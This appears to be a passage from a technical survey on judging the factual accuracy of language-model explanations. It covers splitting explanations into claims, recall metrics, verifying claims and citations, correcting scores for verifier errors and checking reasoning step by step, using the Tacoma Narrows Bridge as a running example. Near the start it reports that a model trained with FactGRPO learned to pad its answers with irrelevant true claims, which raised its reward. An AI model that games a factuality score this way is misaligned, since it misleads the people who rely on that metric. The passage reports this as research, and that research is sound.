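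If Core worked perfectly on the padded bridge explanation, it would discard the ten additions and return the score to 0.6. But the weights only decide which claims stay on the list. The remaining claims all count equally, so the date the bridge opened would still affect the score as much as the reason it fell.

Unintentional padding also raises scores. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with five methods meant to make its answers more factual, and found that about two fifths of the long answers contained true claims unrelated to the question. One of the methods, FactGRPO, rewards supported claims with little regard for relevance, and the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

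When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, factual precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests. The true drops are probably smaller, because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

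### Counting what an explanation leaves out

Factual precision ignores omissions, so SAFE's authors added a measure of recall, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, write as follows:

$$R_K(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}$$

$S(y)$ is the number of supported claims in the text, $P(y)$ is its factual precision, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. If no claims are supported, the score is 0.

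This rewards length, whatever the extra claims are about. With $K$ set at 20, the original bridge explanation has a recall of 3/20 and an F1@K of 0.24, while the padded version has a recall of 13/20 and an F1@K of 0.74. Padding therefore raises the score more than it did under precision alone. SAFE checks for relevance, but obvious facts about a bridge are arguably relevant to a question about that bridge. When Jiang and colleagues scored biographies with SAFE, the obvious ones got 84.8% for factual precision and the ordinary ones got 61.7%.

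$K$ is also hard to choose. VeriScore uses the same formula, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that $K$ is the median number of supported claims in a group of models' answers to similar questions. The target therefore depends on which models are in the group, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing them could shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. If most of the models leave out the same important fact, a text that also omits it can still have perfect recall.

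Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure recall against facts instead of a number. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and asks a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 in two ways. Relevance is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 (written $\tilde r_k$ and $\tilde s_k$), the program computes the importance of each fact $f_k$ and the weighted recall:

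$$\text{imp}(f_k) = \alpha\,\tilde r_k + \beta\,\tilde s_k, \qquad \text{Recall}_w = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ covered}} \text{imp}(f_k)}{\sum_{k} \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each rating matters. Suppose both are 1 and the documents about the bridge yield the five facts below, shown with their ratings.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the explanation? |
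|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-excited twisting destroyed the deck | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| The deck switched from bouncing to twisting shortly before it failed | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
| The wind was about 40 miles per hour | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The collapse was on 7 November 1940 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The bridge opened in July 1940 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |

The explanation covers three of the five facts, so its unweighted recall is 0.6. Its weighted recall is 2.25/6, or about 0.38. Adding ten more obvious facts to the explanation would raise the weighted recall only if those facts were also on the list, and even then their low ratings would limit the increase. Weighted recall is the first score so far that reflects the explanation's failure to cover the main point.

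The list of facts is only as reliable as the documents it comes from. If the program retrieves the old textbooks, "resonance destroyed the deck" could go on the list with a rating of 5, and the explanation would score very well. The documents may also cover too little. When Jafari and colleagues used this approach to score biographies by six models, factual precision was between 6% and 14%, far below what other studies report for comparable models. Most of the failed claims were missing from the evidence, and far fewer contradicted it, so the low scores may be due to thin evidence as much as to inaccurate biographies.

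### When splitting makes the verdicts more accurate

Splitting an explanation into claims shows where it is wrong, which is useful even if the overall verdict stays the same. Researchers have also hoped that splitting would make verdicts on complicated claims more accurate, but their results conflict.

*QuanTemp* (2024), a test of fact-checking on numerical claims, reports that splitting improved macro-F1, the average F1 score, by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some of the questions were about side issues and led the model's reasoning off topic. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

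Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that changing how the same texts are split into claims changes their scores. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that the outcome also depends on how the checker matches evidence to each part of a claim, according to the summary in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026).

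Akhter and colleagues tested that second factor. They took 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students read news articles from around the time of each event, judged each sub-claim, and marked the sentences that justified the verdict. An open model, Qwen3-14B, then decided whether each rumour was true or false. Without splitting, its macro-F1 was 0.564.

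The table shows its macro-F1 when it also received the sub-claims. In one column, each sub-claim came with the sentences the students had marked for it. In the other, the full set of articles about the rumour followed each sub-claim.

| Verdicts supplied with the sub-claims | Own evidence for each | Same evidence repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The students' verdicts | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |
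| Qwen's own verdicts | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Verdicts from a graph network | 0.584 | 0.442 |

The best result is a statistically significant 0.063 above the score without splitting. But Qwen reached it only when given both a human verdict on every sub-claim and evidence that a person had selected. With selected evidence but no verdicts, it did slightly worse than without splitting. With repeated evidence, the students' verdicts produced a gain of only 0.023, which could be chance (p = .124).

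A program working alone is usually closest to the condition with no verdicts and repeated evidence. Akhter and colleagues tested that condition on two other sets of claims. Macro-F1 fell by 0.067 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and by a statistically insignificant 0.011 on a set about COVID-19.

The paper also argues that a verifier does less damage if it abstains when unsure than if it guesses. The graph network, a smaller model that connects tweets to news articles, marked 35.0% of the sub-claims as unverified, compared with 15.8% for Qwen. But the two had similar losses relative to the students' verdicts with selected evidence. With repeated evidence, the loss was 0.185 for the graph network and 0.193 for Qwen. With selected evidence, it was 0.043 for the graph network and 0.030 for Qwen. These differences between the two are small compared with the variation between runs.

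The better argument for abstaining is that the graph network did about as much harm as Qwen, even though it was clearly worse at judging the sub-claims (a macro-F1 of 45.8%, against 56.9% for Qwen). But because it was cautious, it caught only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen caught 31.4%.

The choice of evidence has a much larger effect than abstaining. When a model supplied the verdicts, giving each sub-claim its own evidence instead of the same articles raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16. In the bridge example, that would mean finding measurements of the vortex frequency and the deck's natural frequency for the fourth claim, instead of reusing the article that supplied the dates. The experiment covers rumours from five events and one model's verdicts, so the exact figures may not carry over to explanations.

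Splitting a true sentence into more claims can also make it more likely to be rejected, because many programs accept a sentence only if the verifier accepts every claim in it. If a verifier accepts true claims 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence split into two claims passes 90% of the time, but one split into eleven passes only 57% of the time. Both claim counts are realistic. For one set of single sentences, Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's instructions produced an average of 10.8 claims per sentence and their own method produced 2.4.

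Their method is an example of what a specially trained splitter could do in 2026. They first trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate splits by a model about fifty times larger. They then rewarded it for splits that led a verifier to the right verdict and met a quality checklist. When they rewarded an early version only for its format and the verifier's success, it learned to split less and did worse on unfamiliar material.

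The trained model has to identify relations such as cause and time before it lists any claims, so that the claims preserve them. This should make it less likely to split the claim that resonance made the bridge's deck fail into "The bridge resonated" and "The deck failed".

The training helped modestly. Across six tests, verdicts based on the trained model's claims had an average macro-F1 of 71.8%. The same small model without the training averaged 69.8% with VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% with FActScore's. The much larger model averaged 71.1% with Magomere and colleagues' instructions.

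None of the methods did well on long answers. When the verifier combined its verdicts on claims into one verdict on a whole Copilot answer, every method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported answers) between 50% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The tests also left out claims that require reasoning across several connected facts, which a checker has to do for most explanations.

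## Checking claims against sources

Once an explanation is split into claims, a person or program can look each one up. The verifier writes a search query, retrieves passages, decides which sources to rely on, compares the passages with the claim and gives a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps can make the verdict wrong.

### From a claim to a verdict

The search query determines what evidence the verifier will see. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, for which a language model wrote keyword queries. Each query had to name the facts in the claim, use wording likely to appear in official documents or news reports, and include enough context to exclude similarly named events. In the bridge example, the fourth claim is that vortices struck the deck at its natural frequency. A query in this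 style might be "Tacoma Narrows 1940 vortex shedding frequency deck natural frequency", which should lead to measurements. "Tacoma Narrows resonance" would favor pages that share the claim's wording, and many of those repeat the textbook error.

Finding the right passage seems to be harder than judging it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that fact-checking systems that searched for their own evidence gave the right verdict on 54% to 73% of claims, while systems that received evidence selected by people exceeded 81%. These figures come from different studies, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much poor searching lowers accuracy. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8% when it received written instructions based on the guidelines of Agence France-Presse, a news agency with a fact-checking department. In tests that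 separated searching from judging, most of the benefit came from using the instructions during the search.

Those instructions include checking whether sources are independent of each other. Ten web pages that took the resonance story from the same textbook count as one piece of evidence. A reader checking an explanation also needs pages published after the claim appeared. A search that stopped at 1990 would miss the best-known correction of the bridge story. Researchers testing a fact-checking system often exclude these later pages because they may already contain someone's verdict.

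Comparing a claim with a source relies on textual entailment. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage would also conclude that the claim is true. For example, the passage "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened" entails that the bridge collapsed in 1940, so that claim is supported. It contradicts the claim that the bridge collapsed in December, so that claim is refuted. It neither entails nor contradicts a claim about the wind speed, so the verdict on that claim is "not enough evidence". Many real cases are less clear. Whether the passage entails that the bridge opened in July, for instance, depends on how much arithmetic and rounding the verifier allows.

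A claim judged "supported" can still be false, as can one that is faithful to its source, because the passage it rests on may be wrong.

### Why "refuted" and "not enough evidence" need separate verdicts

FActScore and several later methods use only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so they don't distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention.

A source can support a claim, refute it or leave it unsettled. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They drew 1,000 at random and found a Wikipedia page on the same subject for 567 of them. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each of those 567 articles and compared them with the matching page. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of an article's claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. If the only verdicts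 had been "supported" and "not supported", almost a third of the claims would have failed, and a reader could easily have taken them all for errors.

The unsettled claims could be true or false, so even if every verdict is right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68.4% to almost 99%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low supported share to gaps in Wikipedia's coverage rather than to false claims. As the articles' subjects became more obscure, the unsettled share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. This is good evidence that Wikipedia covers obscure subjects less thoroughly, but weaker evidence that the model stays accurate on them, because a page with less information is also less likely to contain the sentence that would expose a mistake.

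Language models tend to confuse "refuted" with "not enough evidence", so the verifier's instructions included a strict rule and examples. If a claim gives 1920 as the year a school was founded and the page gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the page mentions only that the school is in Paris, there is not enough evidence. A human reviewer checked 99 of the verdicts and agreed with 94% of the "not enough evidence" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. These figures are approximate at best, because the last one means that the reviewer agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts, but the paper reports that the reviewer considered only 24 claims refuted in total.

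Claims that something has not happened are hard to check because few pages record non-events. JSFactCheckBench, for example, includes the claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Annotators marked such claims as supported if none of the retrieved pages mentioned the event. This rule is reasonable for an official announcement, which would have left a public record, but risky for events that nobody would have written down.

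### A benchmark with a fixed date and approved sources

JSFactCheckBench is useful because it records the conditions behind each verdict. To build it, Niwa and colleagues started with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models released in 2023 and 2024. A program split the 170 answers into claims, and 1,913 claims remained after cleaning.

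Every verdict applies to a reference time, normally the date when the researchers collected the evidence. Almost half of the questions (46%) have answers that can change, such as whether a certain headset has a Formula 1 app. Without a date, a verdict that was right last year could count as wrong, or the reverse.

The researchers also decided in advance which sources would count. The 1,397 web domains on their list either belong to government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations or are cited repeatedly by Japanese Wikipedia. They left out blogs, whose authors are often unknown, and two fact-checking sites, which might reveal the verdict. They approved whole domains, so a weak page on an approved site still counts. About a quarter of the pages that decided a verdict were on company websites, and companies have an interest in what people believe about their products.

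Three professional annotators judged each claim separately, using up to ten pages. The work took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim. The evidence supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and did not settle 559. The remaining 175 were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. About one in five of the claims that the evidence could settle was false. That is a far higher share than in *LLMpedia*, probably because the models were older and the questions came from topics on which misinformation was already circulating.

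When only one of three annotators found deciding evidence, that annotator's verdict became the label. This is sensible, since two people can easily miss a page, but it also means some labels depend on one person's reading. Two more people later relabelled 50 claims, and all the labels matched in 94% of cases. But these two saw the passage that the original annotators had chosen, so the relabelling didn't test whether another page would have changed the verdict.

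Niwa and colleagues then tested six models as verifiers, four of them small open models adapted to Japanese. The table shows macro-F1 for the three verdicts when the model was also given the reference time. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Long extract from the right page | Extracts from up to ten pages | Ten pages plus the question and full answer |
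|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.386 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.389 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 0.324 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.691 |

Two of the small models came close to the commercial ones when given the deciding passage, but fell behind when they had to find it among several pages. The test was easier than a real search because, if the annotators had cited a page, the extracts always included the passage they had relied on.

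The last column shows that the small models' scores fell sharply when they also saw the answer that the claim came from, apparently because they treated the answer as evidence for itself. Given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 marked 54% of claims as supported. When it also saw the question and answer, that rose to 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. It is therefore safer, at least with a small model as the verifier, to write the necessary context into the claim and not show the model the rest of the answer.

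All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answer the question than on side claims. These results are for models that received a long extract from the right page.

| Model | Accuracy on direct answers | Accuracy on side claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
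| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |

The gap is statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Claude Sonnet 5. An overall score hides it because the test has about five side claims for every two direct answers. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six but was only fourth on direct answers. The mix of verdicts doesn't explain the gap, since it is almost the same for side claims and direct answers. The gap may exist because direct answers concern the points on which misleading information was circulating, but the study didn't test this. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a verifier would be more reliable on the date of the bridge's collapse than on its cause.

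### Small verifiers trained for the task

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, so researchers have trained small models only to compare a claim with a document. The best known is MiniCheck, from 2024. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCheck's largest version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 14,000 existing entailment examples and 21,000 generated by a much larger model. MiniCheck indicates only whether the document supports the claim, so it doesn't distinguish claims the document contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts.

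The usual test for such verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of human-labelled claims and supplies the document for each claim. The score is balanced accuracy, so guessing gets 50%. MiniCheck's largest version scores 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model about one seventh that size, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines three models, tying the best single model on the public leaderboard. The best score has therefore risen by only about two points since MiniCheck, and the reported margin of error for the GauntletScore result is about one point either way.

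Their paper also reports the error rates behind such scores. Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. About one unsupported claim in three therefore got through, even though the models were given the right document and didn't need to search for it.

A verifier's accuracy also depends heavily on the subject, so its average score is a poor guide to how it will do on an explanation in a particular field. The best systems score around 90% on some of the eleven sets but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. *ThinknCheck* found that MiniCheck did no better than chance on a separate set of scientific claims. *FISCAL* (2025) found that MiniCheck was right about 72% of the time on a set of financial claims. Further training on similar material raised this to 87%, but added only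 about four to six points on two financial tests from other sources.

Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and looked for cases where capable models disagreed with the human label and gave good reasons. People reviewed 344 such cases and judged that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among the nine verifiers ranked.

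ExpertQA was among the sets that changed most. Of the 50 sampled claims labelled unsupported, only 29 kept that label after review, so some of the low scores on ExpertQA probably reflect bad labels. However, the review was itself biased, because it examined only labels that conflicted with models' outputs and would have missed any mistake that the models and the human labellers both made.

### Verifiers that search for themselves

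MiniCheck needs someone else to find the document. A newer kind of verifier decides for itself what to look up. EAVer, which Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, describe, takes a question and a whole answer and works through them in one continuous process:

1. It lists the answer's claims and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low.
2. It groups claims about the same person, thing or event.
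3. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches for evidence about the group.
4. It writes a short note on what it found, which it can use for all the claims in the group.
5. It gives each claim a verdict, supported or unsupported.

The researchers trained small open models on 1,447 worked examples of this process, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct verdicts. The best version had a macro-F1 of 73.4% on one test and 74.1% on another that it had not trained for. It needed about three searches per answer, compared with almost sixteen for the earlier search-based method that used the fewest.

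EAVer still marked 41.6% and 35.9% of the unsupported claims as supported on the two tests, down from about 89% for the same model before training. Someone who relies on it to catch errors will miss more than a third of them.

A model that skips the search when it is confident may miss popular misconceptions. If it has read the resonance story hundreds of times, it may well be confident about it and never look it up. EAVer, which takes this shortcut, was right on 85.1% of its high-confidence claims and scored slightly higher overall than a version without the shortcut. But these averages reveal little about accuracy on the few claims that many sources get wrong, and a search should be required for those.

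### Checking citations

Even when an explanation cites sources, the reader needs to check whether each source exists, says what the explanation attributes to it, and is reliable. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, similarly distinguishes between "ghost references" to works that don't exist, real works that don't support the claim, and real works that are retracted or otherwise of poor quality.

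**Does the source exist?** Invented references are now common enough to appear in the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. The researchers searched for each title in two large academic databases, used a language model to clean up unmatched titles, and looked up the remaining ones on Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how often this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and counted only the excess above that level.

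By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive used mostly by social scientists and lawyers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Most appeared a few at a time in otherwise normal reference lists. The method can't identify which individual references are fake, and AI is only the inferred cause, based on the timing and on the higher rates in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

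Human review caught few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained.

These rates are for references that authors chose to keep. References straight from a model are much worse. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested 69,557 citations from ten models and found that keeping only those given by at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. However, models will agree most readily on famous works, so this filter may reject real but obscure ones.

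A reference's title, authors, journal and identifier should all point to the same work. Nature (2026) reports that a researcher named Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021. It named *Nature* as the journal, although he had never formally published the work, and its identifier did not lead to his preprint. A small mismatch doesn't prove that a reference is fake, since people make mistakes too. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error.

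To check a claim against its source, the verifier tests whether the cited passage entails the claim. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, use two scores for this. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations, taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to. An explanation that cites ten sources for every sentence might have high recall, but its precision will be low if most of those sources are irrelevant.

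Correct answers can have bad citations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 86% of one set of questions about instructional videos, but when people checked the video segments it cited, its citations had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 24.8 out of 100. They checked just ten of its answers, so the exact figure means little, but all four models in the study scored badly on those videos. For written sources, *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) describes a simple test that readers can copy. The researchers hid a citation in an explanation, showed people the source passage, and asked which sentences should cite it. If the citation is good, people will pick the sentences that had it. For the best model, GPT-4, the match between people's choices and the original citations had an F1 of about 0.74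 out of 1.

**Is it reliable?** A source can exist and say exactly what the explanation claims, and still be wrong. For the bridge explanation, a citation of Halliday and Resnick's textbook would pass both of the other checks, and a list of approved publishers would accept it too. To find the problem, a checker would have to look for later corrections or for work by specialists in how wind affects bridges. (A later section discusses what to do when good sources disagree.)

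### Correcting a score for the verifier's mistakes

A verifier's mistakes can also distort the overall score. If 10 of 100 claims are false, and the verifier flags 8 of those along with 9 of the 90 true claims, it reports 17 false claims instead of 10.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| True claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The verifier reports that 83% of the claims are supported, when 90% are true. It judges 89 of the 100 claims correctly, but only 8 of its 17 flags (47%) are right, because true claims, which it can flag by mistake, outnumber false ones nine to one. With the error rates of the verifiers that Hobbs and Hinson measured, the reported share would also be about 83%, but only about 40% of the flags would be right.

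If the error rates are known, the score can be corrected. Let $q$ be the real share of true claims, $r$ the share of true claims that the verifier passes (here 0.9), and $c$ the share of false claims that it catches (here 0.8). The reported share $s$ includes true claims that pass and false claims that slip through:

$$s = r\,q + (1 - c)(1 - q)$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{s - (1 - c)}{r + c - 1} = \frac{0.83 - 0.20}{0.70} = 0.90$$

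The verifier also makes good and bad explanations look more alike. By the same equation, it would report 55% if only half of the claims were true. A real difference of 40 percentage points, between 90% and 50%, would shrink to 28 points.

$r$ and $c$ vary by subject, as the results for science and finance show. If the verifier caught 60% of false claims instead of 80%, a reported share of 83% would mean 86% of the claims were true. It is safer to check some verdicts by hand on the same kind of explanation.

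Suppose that the verifier has judged 1,000 claims with the error rates above, so it has flagged 170 and passed 830. A person draws 34 of the flagged claims and 83 of the passed ones at random and looks them up. With typical luck, 18 of the 34 flagged claims and 81 of the 83 passed claims turn out to be true. Scaling each result up to its whole group gives

$$\frac{170 \times \frac{18}{34} + 830 \times \frac{81}{83}}{1000} = \frac{90 + 810}{1000} = 0.90$$

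This method doesn't require knowing $r$ or $c$. The estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Checking 117 claims by hand without the verifier would give a margin of about 5 points, so the verifier helps only a little. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid for three annotators per claim, the hand checks would cost about $880, compared with $7,500 for all 1,000 claims. The result also depends on the human checkers, who can make mistakes or find nothing that settles a claim.

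The correction works for averages over many claims, but it can't show which flags are right. Someone who needs to rely on a single explanation still has to open the sources for the flagged claims and for any other claims the conclusion depends on.

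## Checking the reasoning between claims

Looking up every premise of an explanation can still leave a false conclusion standing. Take this argument about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge:

> When a deck resonates, its swings grow. The swings of the Tacoma Narrows deck grew before it failed. So the deck resonated.

Good sources support both premises, but the conclusion is false. Swings can grow for other reasons, and here the cause was self-excited twisting. A verifier that works through a list of claims will catch the error only if the conclusion is on the list and the source it finds is right about it. Someone who checks the reasoning can spot the gap without knowing what destroyed the bridge, by noticing that growing swings might have another cause.

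### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises really are true. The argument above is invalid. The worked example comes closer to this one:

> If vortices strike a deck at its natural frequency, the deck resonates. Vortices struck the Tacoma Narrows deck at its natural frequency. So the deck resonated.

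This argument is valid, but it is unsound because the frequencies did not match. A reader can judge its validity from the text alone, but needs sources or measurements to judge its soundness.

Validity applies to deductive links, which hold or fail because of what the claims mean. Many links in explanations are causal. Whether the link in "The bridge resonated, so the deck failed" holds depends on how steel and concrete behave, which you can't determine by logic alone. English uses "so" and "because" for both kinds of link, which can make a guess about causes read like a deduction.

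One way to check a causal link is to write out the general claim it relies on, such as "swings of this size break a deck of this kind". Adding that claim as a premise makes the link deductive, so any doubt about the link becomes doubt about the premise, which someone can look up, calculate or test by experiment. The added premise is often the weakest part of the explanation, and a program that extracts claims from the text will miss it if the model never wrote it down.

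### How errors accumulate

If an argument has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n$$

If each step of an argument has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten steps of a ten-step argument are right is only about 60% ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$). With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 36%. For a ten-step argument to be right nine times in ten, each step has to be right about 99% of the time.

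*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities a verifier gives its steps. An argument can therefore get a low score even if no single step looks doubtful.

The share of steps that are right can be much higher than the share of arguments that are right throughout. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled every step of 200 solutions that language models wrote to recent competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions (5.6%). The solutions in the study averaged about nine steps. If half of the steps were right and the errors were independent, fewer than 1% of nine-step solutions would be right throughout. Claude Sonnet 4's errors weren't independent but came in clusters, partly because the labelling rules count a step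 as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake.

The formula also assumes that the conclusion needs every step. A conclusion supported by three separate reasons may still hold if one of them is wrong. Before counting steps, a checker should work out which ones the conclusion depends on.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole proof unsound even when every later step is locally valid and nothing looks wrong. Checking citations won't catch the error if the false assertion has no citation.

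### Labelling the first wrong step

A step is a piece of the text that makes one complete move, such as a calculation or an inference. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give the following example. The problem is to find a whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$, and a small open model reasoned roughly like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
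3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is the same for an angle and its negative, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The reasoning leads to $n = 28$, but the right answer is 152. The rule in step 3 is missing a minus sign. Step 4 is true by itself but carries the mistake forward, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it wrong. ProcessBench avoids that dispute by asking only for the first wrong step, or for confirmation that there is none.

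Models divide their text into steps of uneven size. Some start a new paragraph for every half-finished thought, and others put several inferences into one paragraph. ProcessBench removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph contained one complete step of reasoning.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error. They could mark a step as wrong for a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. They often hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. This removed about 30% of the solutions and left 3,400. The discarded ones were probably among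 the hardest to judge, so a verifier may score higher on the rest than it would have on the full set.

Other projects treat the steps after an error differently. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect. The instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, allow a later step to count as good if it corrects the mistake. They also count a step as bad, even if it is true, when verifying it would take extensive effort. This last rule is sensible for explanations, because a reader can't use a step that would take even a specialist hours to confirm.

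A verifier trained on labels like these is called a process reward model. It takes the problem and the solution up to a certain step, and outputs the probability that this step is right. Training raises the probability the model gives to the label a person chose. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) popularized the approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 labels on steps and found that training on them worked significantly better than training only on whether the final answer was right. Their model solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of hard competition-style problems.

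Collecting that many human labels is expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. A common substitute is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a bad step or reach the right answer by luck.

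ProcessBench showed that the process reward models available in late 2024 typically failed on problems harder than those they had trained on. They did worse than critics, which are general language models prompted to examine each step, and worse than a verifier that the researchers trained on the labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

### Testing verifiers on harder arguments

By late 2025, models were solving the older test problems so reliably that finding errors in easy solutions had become a poor test. The problems in *Hard2Verify* came from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and most asked for an argument instead of a single number. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Labelling the steps in these solutions took over 500 hours, and 1,080 were labelled right and 780 wrong.

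Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The table shows balanced F1 scores for six of them. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of right steps a verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches, so it differs from the F1 used in earlier sections. Random guessing would score 50 on judging every step.

| Verifier | Judging every step | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
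| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
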